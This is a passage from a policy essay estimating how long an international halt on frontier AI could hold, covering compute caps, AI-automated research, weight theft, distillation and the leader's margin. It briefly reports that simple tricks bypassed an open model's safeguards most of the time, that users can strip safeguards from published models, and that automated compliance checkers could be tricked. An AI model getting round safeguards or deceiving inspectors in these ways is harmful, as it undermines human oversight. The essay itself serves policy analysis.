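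But a model that is dangerous in ordinary use takes far less hardware to run than to train. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Tadepalli also uses an estimate that the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware.

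### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes smooth progress, but some of the largest past gains came from single inventions. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At a normal rate of threefold a year, that is about 1.8 years of progress in one step, or 3.5 years at the top of the interval.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was about 8-fold at the low performance level they tested, 29-fold at a higher one, and perhaps 77-fold at 2017 budgets. They describe progress as long periods of small refinements with an occasional change of architecture. A yearly average fitted over a decade includes such changes but can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

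An early jump harms a halt more than a late one helps it. If a new architecture appears in the second year, a limit that should have held for seven years may last five, and governments may find out only after someone has used the architecture. If no jump comes for ten years, they have more time but can't know that they will keep it. A government could leave a margin by setting its cap about seven times lower, at roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. On the central estimate, that would absorb one more invention as important as the transformer, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless training in the meantime.

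### When ordinary computers are enough

A government could respond by lowering the limit on the size of cluster that anyone may run without monitoring. Suppose a limit of sixteen H100s leaves a comfortable margin of safety today. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years to keep the same margin. A good consumer graphics card has roughly a tenth of an H100's capacity, so the limit would reach a single consumer card after about four and a half years. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, that would happen in a little over two years.

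A government could wait longer if it believed that the danger was still far away. If training a dangerous system now takes the illustrative 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one such card running for a year could train one after about twelve years of threefold annual progress. If consumer cards also improved 1.5-fold a year, that point would come in eight to nine years. If training takes 10^30 FLOP, progress is at the slow rate of 2.1-fold a year, and the cards don't improve, it would come in almost 28 years. These estimates may be too short, because consumer cards have little memory and can't easily hold a large model during training. They may also be too long, because someone determined could buy eight cards instead of one, which would shorten the time by almost two years at threefold annual progress.

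According to *The Closing Window*, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a dangerous system needed only gaming computers. Inspectors can visit a few hundred data centres, and perhaps every university laboratory with a rack of expensive chips. To enforce a halt on gaming computers, a government would have to register the graphics cards, control what software they could run, or search people's homes.

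## Would algorithms keep improving during a halt?

During a halt, training methods would probably improve more slowly than the threefold a year assumed for the dates in the last section. That rate comes from years when AI companies multiplied their chips and research staff, and a halt would stop much of that growth. How far progress would slow depends mostly on how much discovery relies on large experiments and on whether AI systems can take over the research.

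### What researchers need compute for

AI companies use most of their research compute to find out which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments.

Some of the measured progress comes from using known methods at a larger scale, where they work better. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023 came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Training budgets grew about fourfold a year in that period, so measured efficiency could rise even in a year without an important invention. If budgets stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop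 too.

Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover. A method that helps a lot in a large run may help little or even do harm in a small one, so researchers with few chips might discard it. They would also waste time on ideas that look good in small tests but fail at scale.

There is good evidence that algorithms could keep improving under a limit on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original experiments took. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. MIRI's draft treaty allows unmonitored clusters of sixteen H100s, twice the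 limit Barnett considered. A cluster that size could repeat the experiments behind the transformer, which took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, in about two hours.

Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, so he misses the failed attempts and most of the later work showing that the innovation still helped in large models. But researchers short of chips would use them more carefully than these researchers did. The compute behind a typical innovation has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, by 2028 it would reach about 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run. The rise could mean that researchers are running out of ideas that take little compute to develop, or that they use more chips because they have them.

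The transformer is evidence that a compute cap would not stop discovery, because even its eightfold advantage at small scale was large enough for a small team to notice. A cap seems more likely to leave researchers with many promising ideas and no way to tell which of them matter.

### A model in which compute drives research

Whitfill and colleagues published a simple model of this dependence in November 2025. They describe algorithmic efficiency by a factor A, which says how much better methods stretch a given amount of training compute, and assume that it improves according to

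dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^λ,

where E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research. The exponent b, which the paper writes as β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Researchers don't appear in the equation, because the model treats experiments as the bottleneck.

While E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI, so algorithms there would improve almost as fast as the compute for experiments grows. They then connect algorithms and training compute to an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute,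 so halving one halves the other.

For this to hold, a given percentage increase in training compute has to lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's size suited its training data. Two families are limited evidence, and the line flattened a little for the largest models. The test also covered only how training compute affects capability, so it leaves open the question that matters for a halt, which is whether algorithmic progress slows when experiments do.

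Whitfill and colleagues used the model to estimate the effect of an ordinary slowdown in spending, using OpenAI's forecast that spending growth will slow around 2028. The projected date at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

They didn't work out what happens if compute stops growing altogether, but their equation gives the answer. With E constant, the rate of progress depends only on A, and solving the equation gives

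A(t)/A(0) = (1 + b·g·t)^(1/b),

where g is the growth rate of A at the moment of the freeze. Threefold progress a year corresponds to g = 1.1, the natural logarithm of three. If b is 1, methods improve 12-fold in ten years, compared with about 59,000-fold on the old trend. If b is smaller, ideas stay easy to find for longer, and as b approaches zero the old trend returns.

The last column of the table applies the formula to the previous section's example, in which a violator with sixteen H100s needs a 2,500-fold improvement to train a dangerous system in a year.

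| b | Improvement in ten years | Years until sixteen H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | about 2,300 |
| 0.4 | 68-fold | 50 |
| 0.2 | 340-fold | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1,700-fold | 11 |
| Old trend | 59,000-fold | 7 |

The 2,300-year figure isn't credible, because it extrapolates a model fitted to seven years of data across two millennia. But the table shows how much the result depends on b, and the estimate of 0.95 fixes only the ratio of λ to b. The AI Futures Project concluded from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as fast. That gives a rough value of 0.4 for λ and, using the ratio, about 0.4 for b.

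The answer changes if algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as chips, as in an appendix to the paper that gives researchers a weight of about two-thirds. If a halt froze compute but let research staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, this version implies that algorithms would eventually improve about 1.35-fold a year. Sixteen chips would then be enough within 26 years.

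The main model assumes that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The model therefore can't be evidence that such a takeoff won't happen. It also applies only if compute stops growing everywhere, which would not happen if only one actor halted.

### Why the starting date matters

In May 2026, a researcher at the AI Futures Project used its more detailed forecasting model, which includes human and AI labour, to estimate what would happen if compute for experiments and training stopped growing. With Kokotajlo's settings and no halt, AI takes over the coding work in AI research in 2030. Freezing compute at the start of 2027 delayed that to 2039, so progress that would have taken three years took twelve. Freezing it at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031.

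The freeze also lengthened the next stage, from automated coding to superintelligence. That stage took sixteen months without a freeze, well over five years after a freeze in 2027, and four years after a freeze in 2029.

Two years make such a difference because a freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep the ones they have. The project expects compute for experiments to grow two- to threefold a year, so by 2029 researchers would have four to nine times as much as at the start of 2027. They would also have only about 1.2 years of work left at normal speed, compared with more than three.

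Research also slows down gradually. The day after a freeze, researchers can still run the same experiments, and they fall behind the old trend only as they miss out on chips they would have bought. The project's researcher estimated that growth in compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Algorithmic progress would therefore eventually fall to about 30% of its normal speed, but it might average about 50% over the first twelve years. A company a year from its goal when the freeze begins would reach it before the slowdown had much effect.

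The 2027 result now looks optimistic. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier and faster scenario. If he is right, a freeze in 2027 would start closer to automated coding than the May run assumed, and might gain little more time than the run's 2029 freeze.

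If algorithms improve at half their old speed, the violator with sixteen H100s needs about 14 years instead of seven, and at a quarter of the speed, about 28. Habryka guessed that AI progress would run at a quarter of its normal speed without more hardware, and the run with a 2027 freeze matches his guess. But his guess includes both slower algorithmic progress and the end of ever larger training runs. The example already holds the violator's chips fixed, so only the slower algorithmic progress should count, and 14 years is the better figure.

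It is still much shorter than the 50 years in the table for b = 0.4, mainly because the AI Futures Project assumes that the number of human researchers keeps growing. A halt that also took chips away from researchers, as MIRI's would, should slow them more than a freeze does. Others expect limits on hardware to have less effect. In an online discussion of the May run, one participant thought that if all chip production ended, superhuman AI would take only 1.3 to 3 times as long to reach, because enough chips already exist.

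### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates get worse if AI systems can replace the missing researchers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concludes that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the range is about 1.3 to 3 times, AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

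OpenAI's agents are useful for research, but their success varies by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code.

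AI systems seem weakest at deciding what to study. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness would matter more during a halt than it does now, because a violator with sixteen chips would have to choose ideas well and couldn't try many mediocre ones, as a company with plenty of chips can.

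Up to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This speed-up is a problem for the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If time horizons simply followed compute, the growth rate of compute would have had to nearly double too. AI labour, which the model leaves out, is the more natural explanation.

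In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, argues from METR's findings that research has already doubled in speed through additional labour without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which he always found more plausible. Progress on fixed compute could still be much slower if many advances depend on ever larger training runs. AI companies also kept adding chips throughout the period METR studied, so the doubling is weak evidence of what AI researchers could do in a freeze.

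Economists have tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, without much success. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite results from two versions of the same model. In the first, labour is a good substitute for compute. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, additional labour is almost useless without more chips.

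Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in chips or human staff, the question that matters most for a halt. Better algorithms produce better AI systems, which help to find still better algorithms, but ideas also get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second. They estimate that this would require each additional point on a common index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the figure has been rising.

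A loop too weak to cause runaway progress can still shorten a halt considerably. Suppose its strength is a fraction s of the threshold for runaway progress. The loop then effectively multiplies b by 1 − s in the frozen-compute formula, because better AI researchers partly make up for ideas getting harder to find. With b = 0.4 and s = 0.6, the effective value of b is 0.16, and sixteen chips are enough after 14 years instead of 50. At s = 1, the slowdown disappears and the time falls back to seven years. Above s = 1, progress accelerates even without more chips.

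This calculation combines two rough models and assumes that violators can keep training better AI researchers as their methods improve. If the halt prevents that, violators would have only the systems that existed when it began. Those systems might double the speed of research once, but the gain wouldn't compound. This is a strong reason to begin a halt before AI can do most AI research, as Scher and colleagues wanted, and to keep the weights of the best systems from spreading if the halt begins later.

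### A new method that needs few chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive advance to come from a different kind of AI rather than from gradual improvement of today's methods. He argued in 2025 that progress toward human-level AI is limited mainly by the work of researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. He thinks that once they have developed the new approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train superintelligence from scratch, so he doubts that current efforts to delay AI are helping. Scher and colleagues also think that approaches other than deep learning would probably need far less compute, and they write that their agreement would not be robust if one succeeded.

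In the discussion of Plan A, one participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar figure, 88%, but it describes how language models improved between 2012 and 2023. Byrnes predicts a departure from that line of research, so its history is weak evidence for or against his prediction.

A better reply is that a method for building superintelligence would be harder to find with a single data centre than to use in one. If researchers already had the method and ten years to study it, they might well get it to work in a single data centre. But on this view, today's models lack some ingredient of intelligence, and researchers can identify it only by building larger models and studying how they learn. Byrnes would presumably answer that researchers will find the ingredient through small experiments that have little to do with large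 language models. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody knows what the ingredient is.

Plan A relies partly on incentives. It requires companies to publish their research so that none can profit by keeping a discovery secret, and it predicts that this will weaken the race for new methods. A critic pointed out that Google's researchers published the transformer, and that most of the discoveries behind it had also been public. If curiosity and reputation are enough to produce such work, removing the profit won't stop it. Publication would also give everyone a dangerous method at once, including people with secret chips.

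I don't know of any good estimate of the risk. If the chance of such a discovery were 2% a year, it would be 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. Limits on compute would do little to reduce the risk, and governments can't tighten their rules against an idea nobody has had yet.

### Banning the research

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, though Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their draft would ban some work and monitor related work, and governments could extend the restrictions to other approaches that began to look dangerous. Work on particular applications, such as self-driving cars, would continue. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only approved methods, so if inspectors found a new method in one of these runs, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

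The number of people to watch depends on which discoveries one fears. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands reasonable, but the count rises to tens of millions if it includes all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. The lower figure fits if progress comes from large laboratories. If Byrnes is right, the people to watch include academics and hobbyists with toy models, who are more numerous and much harder to identify in advance.

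A ban could slow research a great deal even if some people defied it. Most companies obey the law, investors avoid illegal projects, and few scientists would risk prison for research they couldn't publish. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in experimental compute slows research 2.5-fold. If a tenfold cut in effort has the same effect, every waiting time in the frozen-compute formula becomes 2.5 times as long, and the 14 years with AI researchers become about 35. If effort falls to 1%, the 14 years become about 90.

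On these numbers, a research ban adds more time than anything else in this section. But the research that continued despite a ban would come disproportionately from states with secret programmes and from people with strong convictions. The threat of prison also wouldn't deter AI systems from doing research.

Governments would also have to check that others were complying. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, though he notes that five, such as training researchers in the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense. Of the 28, eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of monitored chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

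He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as defenses against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Other precedents are less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. American intelligence agencies screen their staff with polygraphs, though scientists have not established that these work.

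For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the company had shown the system everything and nobody had tricked it. They could also examine training runs on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would keep a secret group from using a discovery on the world's largest clusters, though the group could still make the discovery on its own chips.

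A leader that imposed a halt on unwilling rivals could use only some of these measures. It could spy on them and reward defectors without their consent, but it couldn't place auditors in their laboratories or read their code unless it could force them to agree. The remaining measures are for finding secret projects, which Scher considers the hardest part of the problem even under a treaty.

AI systems that can do AI research would make algorithmic progress even harder to stop. They are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware. Governments could monitor them more closely than people, since fewer laws and moral objections stand in the way, but only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of the training data for new models so that they would be poor at AI research, but this would not affect models that already exist. Once AI can do the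 research, a secret project would need only chips, and no longer human experts who might reveal it.

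## How long can model weights and know-how be contained?

If AI systems can replace human researchers, how long a halt lasts depends partly on who has such systems when it begins and who can get them later. Models and knowledge of how to build them spread through theft, distillation (training on another model's outputs), open release, publication, and staff changing jobs. A leader can slow all of these during a halt, but it can take back almost nothing that has already spread.

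### How models and know-how spread

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary laptop. A trillion weights would take up about a terabyte, which someone could copy over a fast office connection in a little over two hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the think tank RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights. RAND's researchers thought AI companies would need years of work to hold off the most capable intelligence services.

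A halt makes weights easier to guard. A company that has stopped training new models can keep its strongest ones at a few sites, give fewer people access to them, and limit how fast data can leave those sites. It can't isolate them completely while customers are still using them. If a thief already has a copy, the leader can only try to keep the thief from getting the few chips needed to run it.

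Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, without breaking in to steal its weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers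 it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

During a halt, the leader could close suspicious accounts or refuse foreign customers. It would also stop producing stronger models for followers to distill, so distillation could bring them up to the level of its existing models but no further. The leader couldn't take back the answers followers had already collected, and they could gradually collect more as long as the public could use the existing systems.

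Distillation seems to copy only the skills that the collected answers display. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Yet K3 did much worse at hacking than its general test scores suggested. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on answers about general knowledge and programming. If so, a leader could keep a dangerous skill from spreading through distillation by never letting customers see answers that display it. But Z.ai taught GLM-5.3 to hack another way, by letting it practise finding security flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly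 as good at hacking* (2026).

Open release is the hardest channel to reverse. The US government could order the suspension of all access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice beside Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It couldn't do the same for copies of an open model on thousands of private hard drives. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can strip the safeguards from a published model and run it where no one can monitor it. A halt could forbid new releases, but everyone would start from the best open model available when it began. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which offers some protection, but this may not last. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for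 a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

The papers behind today's models are already public and can't be made secret again. Governments could classify new results, but rivals can learn that an approach is worth trying from the mere announcement of a success. A company can reveal this by publishing its test scores, even if it keeps its method secret.

When AI researchers change jobs, they take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which data to mix and what to do when a large training run goes wrong. California, the home of OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes China's star researchers as a tightly knit circle, many with experience abroad. A halt could make know-how harder to contain by putting thousands of specialists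 out of work at once. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Paying ten thousand AI researchers a million dollars a year each would cost $10 billion a year. A rich state could afford that for decades, but it would not stop researchers who want to build AI for its own sake.

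### The leader's margin in December 2026

Most published estimates of the gap between leaders and followers compare open-weight models with closed ones. Raschka (2026) took the best open model's score on a general index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached it (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps were similar. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

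In cybersecurity the gap looks larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, scored 160 on that index, against 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the leaders (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was about six months behind in general and only four in cybersecurity. The measured gap clearly depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

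These figures could understate the American lead, because American companies may have stronger unreleased models. They could also overstate it, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models private too. A single company's lead is much shorter. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's best model three points behind. A company that halted alone that month would have had almost no lead over its rivals.

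All these measurements also measure only past progress. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Anthropic made that gain in less than two and a half months with its own chips and staff. Moonshot might need longer because it has fewer chips, or less time because it can copy the leader.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States could lengthen its lead to between 12 and 24 months. It sees chips as the decisive input and cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies have kept up through distillation and by getting around chip controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main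 models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which American law allows because it restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. By Anthropic's estimate, if the United States and its allies stopped distillation and closed the gaps in chip controls, Chinese companies would not match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

The premise about chips is sound. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The 12–24 month estimate is less well supported, because Anthropic shows no calculation for it and would benefit commercially if its competitors fell behind. Its argument also assumes that the leader keeps using its extra chips for experiments, an advantage the leader would give up by halting. Twelve to 24 months is therefore an optimistic estimate of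 how long the United States could halt alone before China caught up, and even that would require laws that Congress has not passed.

### Claude Mythos as a test

Anthropic's handling of one model in 2026 gives some idea of how long a leader can keep a capability to itself. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partner organisations that could use the model to secure their own software, and mentions more than 40 others. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more. As late as October, security teams still had to apply to use its advanced hacking capabilities, now through three levels of access. Anthropic therefore withheld general use of the model's hacking skills for at least six months, though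 it disclosed that the model existed and roughly what it could do.

OpenAI almost matched Mythos Preview in 23 days. In tests that AISI published on 30 April, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview extended the lead by completing the attack in six runs out of ten, and it also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. On 9 June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5. Within two weeks OpenAI had a specialised model that beat Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

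Open models took longer. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights after two weeks of safety testing, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models with such abilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI's index still placed it five points below Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first open model to perform comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attacks was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. By that stricter standard, the wait was about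 seven months.

It was hard to predict whether China would allow such a release. In July, three ChinaTalk writers gave estimates of 20%, 35% and 45% for the chance that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos would be released with minimal intervention. They mostly expected Beijing to let ministries and trusted companies use it first. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued for release because small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

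*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had dismissed the restriction in June. That was premature, since in AISI's tests the best open model that month performed about as well as closed models from the previous November to February. The delay was also useful, because Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. But patches reveal where the flaws were. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 used fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

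OpenAI matched Anthropic's Mythos with GPT-5.5 without having to steal it. GPT-5.5 came out so soon after Mythos was announced that OpenAI must have done most of the work before it could learn anything from the announcement. This is a serious problem for any halt that relies on secrecy, because several laboratories follow similar paths and will reach similar results without a leak. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, since Anthropic restricted only its own model while its rivals kept training with as many chips as they could get. An enforced compute cap would have slowed them.

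### When the leader stands still

If the leader freezes the frontier at its own present level and lets everyone else develop up to it, its lead shrinks to nothing even if every country obeys. The time until the others catch up is the initial lead divided by their speed relative to the old pace. The leads in the table are Raschka's general gap, the upper end of the gap in cybersecurity, and the two ends of Anthropic's range. The slower speeds are estimates of progress without new chips, taken from the AI Futures Project's model and Habryka's guess.

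| Lead at the start | Followers at full speed | At half speed | At a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 24 months | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

The longest time in the table requires a lead that nobody has yet and followers who slow down a great deal. Followers may well slow down less than the leader would in their place, because they are trying to reach a level that somebody has already reached.

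A leader could keep its advantage for longer by capping compute instead of capability. Suppose its best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute needed to match that model falls threefold each year. The 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty would then keep rivals from legally training an equally capable model for 5.7 years. Distillation might shorten that to about two and a half years if a student model needs only 3% of its teacher's compute, as in Epoch AI's example. Anyone can also download an open model three months behind the frontier without training anything.

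Such a cap is also unequal, because the leader keeps models that nobody else may build. Many governments have accepted a similar arrangement in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states keep their nuclear weapons and the rest promise not to acquire any. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI leader would be asking China to accept the same kind of terms, and China has far more power to refuse than most states had when the treaty was signed in 1968.

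The shrinking lead matters most if the leader relies on better AI to enforce the halt. The leader might use its models to break into foreign networks, find hidden training runs and sabotage them. As rivals approach the cap, their models get better at defending those networks, and the same attacks stop working. The advantage can fade sooner if rivals use the time to fix security flaws in their software. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a single month than in the whole of 2025. A rival government with a comparable model could do the same for its systems.

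Even if China had an equally good model, the United States could run many more copies of its own because it has about seven times as much computing capacity. The extra copies would help with work such as sifting satellite images and intercepted messages, but would help less in attacking a rival that had fixed the flaws the attacks relied on.

A leader that enforces the halt through chips, money or force doesn't need the best model. If it controls the supply of chips, it can refuse to sell them to a country whose AI is as good as its own. This power also erodes, because the excluded country will build its own chip industry, but factories and lithography machines take much longer to copy than models. The leader can also pay other countries to comply, or punish them economically if they don't, for as long as it is richer or they need its markets. Military force works against a small country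 with one large data centre, but is extremely dangerous against a nuclear power. A leader only a few months ahead would therefore have to build up these other kinds of power before its rivals caught up.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just over four years, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. During that time, knowledge of the bomb spread through espionage, publication and the movement of scientists. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. The American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went home and later helped Britain build its own bomb.

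The United States also tried to control the raw material, joining Britain in an effort to buy up the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium. But Soviet teams found about a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet Union then opened mines in Eastern Europe and at home. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. A leader that relies on a monopoly over an input can badly misjudge how long that monopoly will last.

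This case shows how long a determined state needed to build a bomb when it had a stolen design but still had to build an industry. It was not a halt, because the United States went on building and testing bombs, its 1946 proposal for international control failed, and it never attacked the Soviet programme. The United States also had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so it had less power to compel anyone than the word "monopoly" suggests.

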